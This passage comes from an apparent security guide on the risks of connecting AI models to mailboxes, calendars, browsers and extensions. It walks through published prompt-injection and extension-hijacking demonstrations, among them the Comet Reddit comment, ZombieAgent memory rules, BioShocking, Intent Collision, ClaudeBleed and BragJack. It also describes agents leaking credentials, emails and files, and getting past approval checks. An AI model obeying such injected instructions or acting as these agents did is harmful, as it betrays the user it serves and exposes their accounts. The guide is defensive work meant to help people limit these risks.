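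Users who are willing to give up some features can further limit the ways data could leak. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting, available for some personal accounts and workspaces, that limits the requests ChatGPT's tools can make to the web and other services. For the ordinary settings, OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* still warns that some features involving network access carry risks, especially prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address.

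Other companies' limits have also had gaps. Willison had admired how Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent exfiltration, but in 2026 Ayush Paul found a hole in that design, as Willison records in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. A vendor's link check is therefore a reason to expect fewer leaks, but it is still safer to keep the most sensitive data stores disconnected.

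### Invitations that arrive without approval

On 12 September 2025 Eito Miyamura, a security researcher, demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT that began with a calendar invitation. The invitation contained instructions, and the attacker needed only the victim's email address to send it. When the user later asked ChatGPT for help with their calendar, ChatGPT read the event, searched Gmail and leaked private messages. (Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* (2025) doesn't specify the outlet.)

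A calendar is useful to an attacker because it can add an event before the user has agreed to it. People who are wary of email from strangers may not expect strangers to write to their calendar. ChatGPT's settings increased the risk because, once a user had connected Gmail and Google Calendar, ChatGPT could consult them automatically. A routine question could then bring in the attacker's text and the user's mailbox without the user choosing either.

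Tom's Hardware reports no fix by OpenAI and recommends changing Google Calendar's "Automatically add invitations" setting, which can limit the calendar to events from known senders or events the user has accepted. In ChatGPT, the user can turn off automatic use of the Google connectors and select them manually. Neither change helps much against an attacker the user already knows. Nassi and colleagues note that earlier contact may be enough to make someone a known sender, and they include spouses, employers and former friends among the possible attackers. Limiting the calendar to accepted events at least requires the user to respond to each invitation before it is added.

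### Attacks that stay in memory

ShadowLeak worked once for each request. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows how an attacker could make the leak continue by using ChatGPT's memory, which saves information about the user for later chats and is on by default. In Radware's test, a user gave ChatGPT a file containing hidden instructions, and ChatGPT saved two rules from it to memory. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker and carry out its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

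ChatGPT would still follow the saved rules if the user closed the chat, deleted the file and started again the next day. The attacker could also change the instructions by sending another email. OpenAI had tried to keep connectors and memory apart within a chat by blocking the use of memory after a connector, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector. According to SecurityWeek, ChatGPT read the saved rules and carried out the attacker's instructions before answering the user.

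Radware also had ChatGPT collect email addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which could then email the same attack to each address. Colleagues would be likely targets because a work mailbox contains many of their addresses. In another test, the researchers got ChatGPT to give harmful advice by changing medical history it had stored, which didn't require sending any data out.

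Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Memory still belongs on two of the lists because it stores private information and can become a source if the assistant saves text from a stranger's file. Users who don't need memory can switch it off before connecting an account. Those who keep it on should check the saved entries after giving the assistant a suspicious document, because deleting the document won't delete those entries.

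### Requests that hide nothing

An attacker may not need hidden instructions. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) tested whether an agent that handles email would fall for the messages that criminals send to people. Varonis, which sells data security products, connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox filled with invented business data. It ran four scenarios on two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each scenario used two sets of instructions, the stricter of which told the agent to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

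In the first scenario, someone claiming to be the team leader, "Dan", wrote from an outside Gmail address and asked for access to a test system during an emergency. The agent found cloud keys, database passwords and server credentials in the mailbox and sent them to him. It failed under both sets of instructions. In its reasoning trace afterwards, the agent acknowledged that it had broken the policy. The second message was a casual request for a customer list, supposedly from a colleague working at home. The agent sent the details of 247 business customers, again under both sets of instructions.

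The agent was better at resisting technical tricks. When it received a fake gift card offer under the weaker instructions, it opened the site and typed in made-up credentials before recognising the fraud. Under the strict instructions, it blocked the attempt immediately. In the last scenario, a malicious app asked for access to the Google account through OAuth. The agent examined where the request led and stopped before giving consent. Varonis gave only partial credit for both scenarios, because just visiting an attacker's page carries some risk.

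Varonis distinguishes this "agent phishing" from indirect prompt injection, though it admits that the two overlap because a polite request still contains an instruction. The difference matters when choosing a defence. Software that strips hidden text from an email would have left Dan's message intact, since every word was visible and plausible. The check on who had sent it failed. Ordinary software can compare a sender's address with the company directory every time, however urgent the email sounds.

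Varonis does not report how many times it ran each scenario, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often. The failures also depended on how Varonis had set up the agent. OpenClaw's developers had no single flaw to repair, and the fixes Varonis suggests are for the organisation using the agent. The organisation could require a person's approval before the agent emails a new address, and block any task that began with an outsider's email from reading internal files or customer records. Adding a section on email safety to the agent's instructions helped in the less serious scenarios but didn't stop the agent from giving away credentials. A mailbox connection without permission to send would have prevented both complete failures.

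### Devices connected to the assistant

Nassi and colleagues, one of whom works for the security company SafeBreach, used calendar invitations to control devices in a home. When a user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read an event title that the attacker had written. After the user's next ordinary reply, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the title. In other tests on Android phones, Gemini started a Zoom call that showed the user on video, or opened a web page that revealed the user's approximate location. The researchers tested all of these attacks on their own accounts.

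Google had tried to separate the parts of Gemini by using specialised agents for jobs such as reading the calendar or controlling the home. Only a central model could start an agent, and each agent's working text was private. But the calendar agent had to pass its results to the central model, and those results included the attacker's text, which could then make the central model start the home agent. Nothing checked whether the command to open a window came from the user or from an event title. The delay also made the attack harder to catch, because by the time Gemini acted, it was responding to a new message from the user.

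The researchers rated ten of the 14 scenarios they assessed as high risk or worse, including opening the windows, which could let in a burglar. The ratings are their own judgements, based on a method from the car industry. They gave most of the attacks a high likelihood because the attacker needed only an email address, an ordinary computer and less than a day to prepare.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google said in a statement on 26 June that it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had given it videos of them working.

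A list of the ways data can leave covers little of the danger in a connected home, because a window can open without any data leaving. The user needs a separate list of the devices the assistant can operate, with a note of what could happen if each one acted at the wrong time. Lights are easy to switch off, but a lock or window that opens while nobody is home may cause harm before anyone notices. Leaving such devices disconnected is sensible if the user rarely needs to control them through the assistant.

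### Why a mailbox reaches further than its contents

A mailbox counts as one store in the table, but it can give access to many other accounts. Shops, social networks and workplace systems send password-reset links to it, and some send one-time sign-in codes. Anyone who can read those messages in time may be able to take over the accounts. Discussing Rehberger's plugin demonstration, Thacker (2023) noted that reading someone's email can lead to the takeover of most of their other accounts.

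Many sites let anyone request a password reset by entering an email address, so an attacker can trigger a reset email and then try to get the assistant to leak the link. Permission to read mail is enough for this if there is also a way for the link to reach the attacker. If the assistant can also send and delete mail, it could forward the reset email and remove the evidence. In Willison's example of an attack by email, the attacker asks the assistant to do this with the user's password resets.

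Reset links and codes usually expire, which limits an attack like ShadowLeak because the attacker has to wait for the user to start a task. Expiry is less of an obstacle with an agent that monitors the inbox all day, like the one Varonis built, or with an instruction stored in memory that runs every time the user sends a message.

Before connecting a mailbox, the user should list the accounts that send resets or codes to it and check which of them someone could enter using only the email. A small shop may accept an emailed code where a bank may ask for more. For the most important accounts, the user can move recovery messages to a separate address that no assistant can read. Replacing emailed codes with an authenticator app or a passkey (a sign-in key stored on the user's device) also helps, but only if the site no longer allows recovery by email. The user should also check old messages for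 passwords, because people send them to each other and forget about them. The credentials that Varonis' agent gave to "Dan" were in its mailbox.

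## Letting an agent browse while signed in

If the user is signed in to a mail site, an agent working in the same browser can read the mailbox, even if the user never connected it to an assistant. The agent can open it at any time, even during an unrelated task. Text that a stranger wrote on one website can therefore lead the agent to act in the user's account on another.

### Why the same-origin policy doesn't contain an agent

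Browsers have had the same-origin policy since 1995, but it restricts only the scripts that websites run. In cross-site request forgery, one site gets the browser to send a request to another site where the user is signed in. Many sites also defend against this attack by putting a secret value in each form and rejecting any submission without it. The same-origin policy stops a hostile page from reading the form, so the page can't learn the value.

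An agent doesn't have to break either defence. Suppose the user has a forum thread and a mailbox open in the same browser and asks the agent to summarise the thread:

1. A stranger has posted a comment telling the agent to look for a sign-in code in the user's mail.
2. The agent reads the comment with the rest of the thread and takes it as part of the task.
3. The agent switches to the mailbox. The mail site receives the user's cookies and shows the inbox.
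4. The agent reads the code, goes back to the forum and posts it as a reply.

No script from the forum touched the mailbox, so the browser had nothing to block. The agent used genuine forms, which already contained the right secret values. It carried the code from one site to the other in its working text, where the same-origin policy doesn't apply. To stop this, other software would have to track where the code came from or detect that the user had asked only for a summary.

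To keep the agent out of their email, the user would have to sign out of the mail site. If they only closed the mailbox tab, the agent could open a new one and the browser would send the same cookies.

### The Comet disclosure

Brave, which was developing an agent for its browser, found an attack of this kind in July 2025 while comparing its design with Perplexity's Comet. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a demonstration that began with a public Reddit comment containing instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user only clicked Comet's button for summarising the page.

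Comet opened the user's Perplexity account page, copied their email address and asked Perplexity to send a one-time sign-in code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was signed in, read the code, and posted the address and the code in a reply to the Reddit comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account. Comet had given its model part of the Reddit page without distinguishing the page's text from the user's request, and no safeguard checked whether summarizing the page required opening the user's email.

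Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, which Brave found incomplete on 28 July. The flaw seemed to be fixed by 13 August, and Brave published its account a week later. It then added a note that further tests had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack. Chaikin and Sahib don't say what Perplexity changed, so a user can't tell whether it added a firm limit or only made the model better at recognising hostile comments.

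Brave recommends that browsers keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that users who only want a summary don't start a powerful agent by accident. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released ChatGPT Atlas.

### Seven agentic browsers compared

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested whether the weakness affected more than one product. In late January and early February 2026, they examined seven products, including Atlas with and without its Agent Mode, which let it take actions on pages.

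The researchers built harmless pages about a person called Alice. One page said that she likes cats, and a frame (a second page displayed inside the first) said that she likes horses. If an agent mentioned horses when asked about Alice's animals, it had read the frame. Other pages tested whether agents would read different tabs, fill in forms or obey instructions in a page. The researchers counted a behaviour as present if they saw it once, and as absent if they didn't see it in at least three tries. The results therefore don't measure how often each product did something.

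| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Obeyed a simple instruction in the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
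| Atlas without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | After permission to switch to Agent Mode | After permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Firefox had the most restrictive design. Its agent received only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. Hostile text could distort the summary, but the agent could not act on another site. Claude for Chrome was the most powerful because it could run its own code in any page, including inside frames from other sites. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

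A hostile site can use an agent to get another site's data if the agent can read the other site's content, can put that content somewhere the hostile site will receive it, and follows the hostile site's instructions. Atlas in Agent Mode, Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet met the first two conditions. The third requires a successful prompt injection, so these four products could keep a hostile site from getting another site's data only if the agent resisted the injection.

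The researchers completed the data theft only on Atlas. Their page contained a frame from another site and a form that submitted itself. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas included the frame's text and typed the summary into the form, which sent it to the attacker's server. The theft also worked in reverse, with the frame taking text from the surrounding page. The reverse is more worrying because many ordinary pages carry advertisements in frames, whereas sensitive sites often refuse to load inside another site's page, or the browser withholds their cookies there.

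OpenAI declined the report because the researchers had not shown a full prompt injection. The objection is partly fair, because they used a simplified injection and tested agents' obedience by telling them to do whatever a page specified, which is help a real attacker wouldn't get from the user. But the researchers had set out to test what an agent could reach after an injection, and other teams have repeatedly produced injections that work. The refusals by Claude, Gemini and Comet warrant the same caution, because the test instruction was deliberately crude.

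Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, according to the University of Washington. Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study, which rated the company's Edge browser among the safer products.

Memory can also carry information between websites. When the researchers asked Comet late in their tests which animals Alice liked, it combined facts from earlier chats and pages. Similarly, an agent might remember a false telephone number from a fake bank page and give it to the user weeks later as the bank's own. The agent would only have to read the fake page once, and the page wouldn't need to contain a prompt injection.

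### BioShocking

In June 2026, the browser security vendor LayerX published an attack in which a hostile page misled the agent about its situation. LayerX named the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose main character is brainwashed into accepting a false reality. The company tested it on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude's Chrome extension.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a test in which LayerX tricked six agents with a game. The user asked each agent to solve a puzzle on an attacker's web page. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, so the agent learned that ordinary rules didn't apply in the game. A later step sent it to an address that redirected to the user's GitHub code repository, where LayerX had put a harmless text file in place of real credentials for logging in to other computers. All six agents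 copied the file's contents and gave them to the attacker's page to finish the game.

A model trained to refuse credential theft can do so only if it recognises the theft. In this test, the game gave each agent an innocent explanation for what it was doing. The setup lacked a check between the game and the signed-in account that didn't depend on the agent's interpretation. LayerX suggests requiring confirmation before an agent reads from such an account, and letting users limit an agent's access in advance.

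LayerX reports that OpenAI fixed the problem and that Perplexity closed the report without acting. Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't respond. Anthropic patched its extension, but LayerX found that the patch failed. LayerX doesn't say how many attempts the attack needed on each product, so its results can't be used to rank the six. The attack also relied on a user asking an agent to play an unfamiliar game, which is less common than asking for a summary.

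### Intent Collision

Zenity's later demonstrations began with more ordinary requests. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, had disclosed a first group of attacks on Comet in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026). On 5 August it presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. The attacks use a technique Zenity calls Intent Collision. The attacker's text presents the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task, so the agent combines the two in one plan and treats both as part of what the user asked for.

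Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks that began with a comment under a post on X. The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment led Atlas to the attacker's website, where it found instructions to complete other tasks first. In one attack, Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was signed in, and sent a phishing message to every contact. In the other, it filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

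Atlas had several checks that judged whether a page looked malicious or whether the user wanted an action, and Zenity got past all of them. Zenity could not get past a limit in Atlas's code that stopped the agent from pressing the final purchase button. But the limit didn't cover other ways of buying, and Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, placed the order when Atlas asked it to.

Zenity reported both attacks on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February. Zenity wrote in August that there was no patch, because an agentic browser is meant to read pages and act on them. According to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, an OpenAI spokesperson disagreed, saying that the company had deployed an update earlier in the year and that the protections also covered the browser in the new ChatGPT app. Zenity's write-up covers only Atlas,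 so it doesn't show whether the protections work in the new app.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that began when a user asked Claude to summarise recent emails. Instructions hidden in one message made Claude run the attacker's code in the browser. The code copied the inbox to the attacker's server and shared every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker. The attacker would keep access to those files even if the user changed their password. Zenity also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts by requesting sign-in codes and reading them in the user's mailbox.

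In one of its modes, Claude asked for approval before acting, but this didn't prevent the attack. Claude could run code without getting approval for the site concerned. In the Drive attack, the hidden instructions added Drive to the plan Claude showed the user, and a plan to read email and help with Drive looked reasonable enough to approve. Hossen's agent also approved an outsider's access, which appeared to be part of its task. Anthropic closed the first report as "informative" on 27 January 2026 and said the second was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity wrote in August that the weaknesses remained.

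The attacks on Comet reached beyond websites. When the user asked Comet to accept a calendar invitation, text in the invitation led it to read files on the computer and take over the user's 1Password vault through an unlocked browser extension. Perplexity then firmly blocked access to local files. *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* says that Zenity's researchers later found two ways around the block and reported those too. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Perplexity has since fixed the file access problem.

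Zenity also attacked programs running on the user's computer. Many developers' tools have web pages that only the same computer can open, and the tools often trust anyone who opens those pages. Comet gave the attacker control of the machine through such tools, Gemini in Chrome did the same through a notebook program for running code, and Copilot in Edge corrupted a database. Google and Microsoft had tried to keep their agents away from these pages, but Zenity bypassed the blocks. In the Washington study six months earlier, Copilot in Edge couldn't type into a page. Either Microsoft had added abilities since then or Zenity used a more capable mode, so a product's rating may soon be out of date.

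Google was the only one of the five companies to patch every flaw Zenity reported, according to SC Media, and it paid the researchers $1,000. The others said some flaws couldn't be reproduced, were already known or weren't worth fixing. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) calls the behaviours design choices rather than vulnerabilities, which helps explain why a company might close a report even though the demonstration worked.

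All the attacks in this section so far were demonstrations by researchers, and none of the write-ups reports a criminal using them on a real user. At the same conference, Zenity (2026) described an active criminal campaign against agents, but it spread through "skills", packages of instructions that people install for their agents, and involved no web pages or emails.

### Choosing what the agent can reach

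Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now. Someone who still wants to use one can reduce the damage in four ways. The table applies each measure to four of the demonstrations. The researchers tested only Claude's approval mode, so the other entries are inferred from the steps of the attacks.

| Measure | What the user gives up | Comet: code from Gmail | BioShocking: GitHub credentials | Atlas: messages on WhatsApp | Claude: inbox and Drive |
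|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate profile with no sensitive logins | Help with accounts in the everyday browser | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Rules out the task |
| Signed-out browsing | Any task that needs an account | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Rules out the task |
| List of permitted sites | Open-ended searching | Stops it if Gmail isn't listed | Stops it if the list also applies to redirects | Stops it if WhatsApp isn't listed | Stops it only if the list also limits the code Claude runs |
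| Supervised use | Much of the time saved | May stop it | May stop it | May stop it | Approval mode failed |

**A separate browser profile** is the best general measure. Each profile has its own cookies and history, so the agent can use only the accounts the user signs in to there. This is somewhat inconvenient because the agent can't help with a page open in the everyday profile, and the user has to keep other accounts out of the agent's profile. For example, choosing "Sign in with Google" on a shopping site also signs the profile in to Google, which gives the agent access to Gmail and Drive.

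The profile shouldn't contain saved passwords or a password manager, given what happened to the 1Password vault. It should also have as few other extensions as possible, because some can hijack the agent. A profile doesn't separate the agent from files or programs on the same computer, so a developer who runs databases or code notebooks locally needs a virtual machine or another device.

**Signed-out browsing** goes further and suits tasks such as comparing prices or reading public documentation. Atlas offered it as a setting in Agent Mode, and OpenAI promised on its help page that the agent wouldn't be logged in to accounts without the user's specific approval, as Futurism reported. While signed out, the agent can't place an order, open a private document or see members-only prices. A hostile page can still make it give a false answer.

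Even when an agent browses signed out, the user is rarely signed out of every account. All seven products in the Washington study required an account with a provider, and the Comet attack began by reading the user's address from such an account. A user who relies on signed-out browsing should switch off memory and keep sensitive files out of the account the agent uses.

**A list of permitted sites** lets the agent work in one account while keeping it out of the user's other accounts. The browser or extension has to enforce the list, because the model may not follow a written instruction to stay on certain sites. The user has to know in advance which sites the task needs, so a list doesn't suit research that follows links to unforeseen sites.

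The combination of sites on the list matters more than their number. The Comet attack used only Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail, all of which a user might consider trustworthy. Strangers can write on Reddit and replies there are public, so a site like that shouldn't be on the same list as a mailbox. The user should also settle the list before the agent reads anything, because Zenity's attack on Drive worked by adding a site to a plan that the user then approved.

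Google has a more automatic safeguard, meant to limit Chrome's agent to sites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how the browser decides which sites are related, or how easily hostile text could change that decision. Researchers have also proposed new browser rules for agents, but users can't rely on them yet.

**Supervised use** means watching the agent and stopping it when it leaves the task. It takes the most time. Futurism described an early agent that took 10 minutes to put three items in an Amazon basket and 16 minutes to find flights. Someone watching might well notice WhatsApp opening during a newsletter sign-up. But SC Media reports that Zenity's demonstration on Comet took over a whole PC in about five seconds, and Claude's hidden code copied an inbox while the user received the summary they had asked for.

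People also stop reading approval requests that appear often. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* raises this risk about Claude's approval mode. Supervision works best alongside one of the other measures, on short tasks where the user can see each step and undo mistakes.

None of the four makes it safe for a browser agent to summarise a mailbox, because the agent reads strangers' messages in a session that also lets it send mail. A read-only connector that cannot send data out is a better choice for that task.

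## Checking the assistant's extension and the other extensions installed

Even if an assistant reaches a mailbox only through a connector, its answers usually appear in a browser tab, where other extensions may be able to read them or enter questions. If the assistant works through an extension, other extensions may also be able to send it commands. Anyone installing an assistant's extension therefore also needs to check the other extensions in the same browser.

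### How an extension works

Every extension includes a file called a manifest, which lists the browser functions and websites the extension requests permission to use. Permissions for websites are called host permissions. Chrome warns the user about the most important permissions at installation. The broadest warning is that the extension can read and change all the user's data on all websites.

An extension's code can run in two main places. Content scripts run inside web pages, where they can read text, fill in forms, and add or relabel buttons. The background part runs outside any page and can use the browser functions declared in the manifest, such as opening tabs or downloading files. A content script has to message the background part to use those functions. An assistant's extension usually also has a side panel where the user types requests, and other extensions' content scripts can't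 access it.

The manifest can also name websites whose pages may send messages to the extension. When a message arrives, the browser identifies the website it came from, but not who wrote the code that sent it. A developer can set an extension's content script to run as part of the page itself. If another extension runs a script this way on a website that the assistant accepts messages from, its messages look the same as the website's own.

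An agent needs broad permissions to be useful. According to Zenity Labs, Claude's extension can get an outline of a page's buttons and fields, the page's text, or a screenshot. It also has to click and type on any site where the user may want help. A broad permissions warning is therefore normal and doesn't show whether an agent is safe.

An ad blocker often triggers the same warning because it has to find and hide advertisements on every page. The permission isn't limited to advertisements, so the extension could also read an open email or a reply from ChatGPT, or change what either page shows. Grammar checkers and shopping tools often have this access too.

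Many ad blockers also use a Chrome function called declarativeNetRequest, which lets an extension give the browser rules for handling network requests. Rules that only block requests don't need access to any website. To redirect requests or change the security instructions a website sends with its pages, the extension needs host permission for the sites involved. Some ad blockers can work with blocking rules alone, which makes them a better choice for a browser that also runs an assistant.

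### ShadowPrompt: accepting the wrong sender

Claude's extension had a feature that started practice tasks for new users. A page on claude.ai sent the extension a message containing a prompt, and the extension passed it to Claude as if the user had typed it. Koi Security, which sells software for monitoring extensions, found that any website could misuse this feature to control the assistant of anyone who visited one of its pages. The extension had more than 3 million users. The Hacker News (2026) reported the attack, named ShadowPrompt, in March, after the companies involved had fixed the flaw.

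The attack depended on two mistakes. Anthropic had set the extension to accept prompts from every subdomain of claude.ai (any address ending in .claude.ai), when only the main site needed to send them. One subdomain held code from another company, Arkose Labs, which supplies Anthropic's CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots). Arkose had left an old version of the test on its server, and that version accepted text without checking which website sent it, then displayed the text in a way that let code inside it run.

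An attacker's page could load the old test in an invisible frame and send it code. The code then ran at a claude.ai address, so the extension accepted its prompts. The user didn't have to click on anything and saw no request for permission. In Koi's demonstration, the attacker got a lasting access token for the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts.

Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepts these messages only from the exact claude.ai address. It closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions would remain exposed until Arkose repaired the test. Arkose did so on 19 February, and Koi confirmed on 24 February that both repairs worked. Koi advises users to use version 1.0.41 or later.

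On 10 June, Weizman and Bashan (2026) reported in *MaXSS & Spyder* that two other assistants' extensions, Sider and MaxAI, had critical vulnerabilities. They wrote that websites could exploit these flaws to compromise more than 10 million browsers.

### Extensions that take over the assistant

Anthropic's fix made the extension check the sender's address exactly, but the address doesn't show which code on the site sent the message. Another extension with access to claude.ai could still run a script there and pass the check.

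LayerX had described a simpler form of this problem in 2025 and called it "man in the prompt". A chatbot's text box is part of a web page, so an extension that can change the page can type a prompt, submit it and read the reply. The site doesn't check whether the user typed the prompt. If the user has connected a mailbox, the extension can use a prompt to get information from it. The attack works against people who use only connectors and have never installed an assistant's extension. No single patch can remove the problem, because browsers let extensions change pages by design.

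In April 2026, LayerX used a small extension with access to claude.ai to attack Claude's extension, in an attack later known as ClaudeBleed. The small extension's script ran as part of the claude.ai page and sent prompts through the practice-task feature. In response, Claude shared a Google Drive file named "Top Secret" with an outsider and took code from a private GitHub repository. In another test, it summarised the last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

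Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the script could provide it by repeatedly sending a general approval. The extension didn't tie each approval to one action or check that it came from the user. LayerX also got past some refusals by changing what Claude saw. For example, it relabelled a "Share" button as "Request feedback" and asked Claude to click it.

LayerX's extension had access to claude.ai, although LayerX says it had no permissions. It requested no special browser functions, but it declared a script for the site, which Chrome counts as access. Checking which extensions can access claude.ai would reveal such an extension, but a user who looks only for long lists of permissions could miss it.

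LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about it and would remove the feature that accepted the messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept the feature but added approvals in the side panel, which another extension can't click. LayerX found that these approvals didn't help if the user had chosen the "Act without asking" mode. LayerX could also open a second panel that behaved as though the user had chosen that mode.

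#### The simulated click

Later in May, Anthropic limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks, so another extension could no longer write its own prompt. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google Doc and its comments. The user normally starts a task by clicking a button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a person or a script produced each click, but Claude's extension didn't check this record. Another extension with access to claude.ai could therefore start a task by adding the button to the page and clicking it.

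Manifold Security found the flaw and reported it to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News (2026) examined version 1.0.80 and found the flaw still there, with no patch as of 14 July. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the researchers objected that the May change restricted which requests could be made without restricting who could make them.

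A simulated click alone gives an attacker less than ClaudeBleed did. The attacker can't choose the wording of the task, and Claude's answer appears in the side panel, where other extensions' scripts can't reach it. But the attacker could also email the user hidden instructions and then use the click to make Claude read them. Attacks like ShadowLeak are limited by having to wait for a user's request, and the click would remove that wait. Manifold didn't report testing this combination.

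When The Hacker News examined the extension, the default setting required the user to approve the task before Claude read anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran silently. Manifold also found that the panel could start without approval checks if its address contained a particular setting. Only Claude's extension could create such an address, so outsiders couldn't exploit this second flaw directly, but another bug could have exposed it.

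According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Claude now approves actions automatically by default when a classifier judges them safe and consistent with the user's request. A simulated click might defeat the consistency check, since the extension treats the click as the user's request. The announcement doesn't mention ClaudeBleed or the simulated click, and its published tests cover instructions hidden in content, not requests from another extension. Users can switch off automatic approval, and should if other extensions in the same profile can access claude.ai.

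#### BragJack

In September 2026 Gal Weizman of the company Forever Security published BragJack, an attack on five products. According to Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), the malicious extension needed only declarativeNetRequest, the function many ad blockers use, and ordinary permission to change pages. The user had to install the extension first. Weizman had seen no criminals using the method.

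The products differed in detail but shared one weakness. The agent could do things that no ordinary website can, such as read files on the computer, and it took commands from its maker's web page. Another extension that could run code in that page could issue the same commands. Weizman calls this "Prompt Forcing". Unlike in indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives where the agent expects the user's request, so training a model to distrust web pages won't help much.

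In Chrome, the page was the Gemini web app that the browser loads in its side panel. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* explains that the extension weakened the app's protections and replaced one of its scripts. Users expect an extension to change websites, and may want it to change Gemini's site in an ordinary tab. But the app in the panel could also open local files and take screenshots, so changing it gave the extension abilities the user had never approved. Google should have protected the panel from other extensions' network rules. It released a fix in early January 2026, according to Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks security research team that reported the flaw.

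Comet accepted commands from several Perplexity addresses, including a test site that was less well protected than the main one. The test site normally redirected visitors to the main site, but Weizman's extension stopped the redirect, ran its own code on the test site and told the agent to summarise the last five emails and send the summary to another address. In Edge, Microsoft had separated the agent's thinking from its actions with two modes, Think and Do. Weizman found that an extension could insert a prompt at one point during the switch between them, and then restored the agent's ability to act.

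Variants also worked on Opera Neon, another agentic browser, and on Claude's extension. Trent (2026) writes in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that Google and Microsoft issued patches and that the other companies paid bounties. A company that paid a bounty accepted the report but may not have delivered a fix to users. The table gives the latest status in these reports.

| Attack and product | What the attacker needed | Missing check | Repair status |
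|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt: Claude's extension | A visit to the attacker's page | Whether the message came from the exact claude.ai address | Repaired on 15 January 2026; CAPTCHA repaired on 19 February |
| "Man in the prompt": chatbot websites | An extension with access to the chatbot's page | Whether the user typed the prompt | No single patch possible |
| ClaudeBleed: Claude's extension | An extension with access to claude.ai | Which code on the page sent the message | Partly repaired on 6 May 2026, with further limits later that month |
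| Simulated click: Claude's extension | An extension with access to claude.ai | Whether a person clicked | Unrepaired on 14 July 2026 |
| BragJack: Gemini in Chrome | An extension able to change pages and network requests | Whether the panel was running only Google's code | Repaired in Chrome 143.0.7499.192 |
| BragJack: Copilot in Edge | As above | Whether the user wrote the prompt that arrived during the change of mode | Repaired in Edge 150.0.4078.48 |
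| BragJack: Comet | As above | Whether the command came from Perplexity's own code | Bounty paid; no repaired version named |
| BragJack: Opera Neon and Claude's extension | As above | Whether the command came from the company's own code | Bounties paid; no repaired versions named |

Chrome and Edge normally update themselves, so the two version numbers matter mainly to organisations that hold back updates. For products without a confirmed fix, the user can remove the other extensions that the attack would need.

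### Extensions that collect conversations

Researchers staged the takeovers above, but hundreds of thousands of people have installed extensions that copied their conversations with chatbots. Such an extension could read a user's email without access to their mail site, because a connected assistant may quote messages when the user asks about them.

OX Security found two of these extensions in the Chrome Web Store. One offered ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in a browser sidebar and had 600,000 users, and the other was similar and had 300,000. Both imitated a legitimate product from the company AITOPIA. According to The Hacker News' *Two Chrome Extensions Caught Stealing ChatGPT and DeepSeek Chats from 900,000 Users* (2026), both extensions prompted users to share anonymous analytics data. If users agreed, the extensions copied complete ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations from the page and sent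 them to their operators every 30 minutes, along with the address of every open tab.

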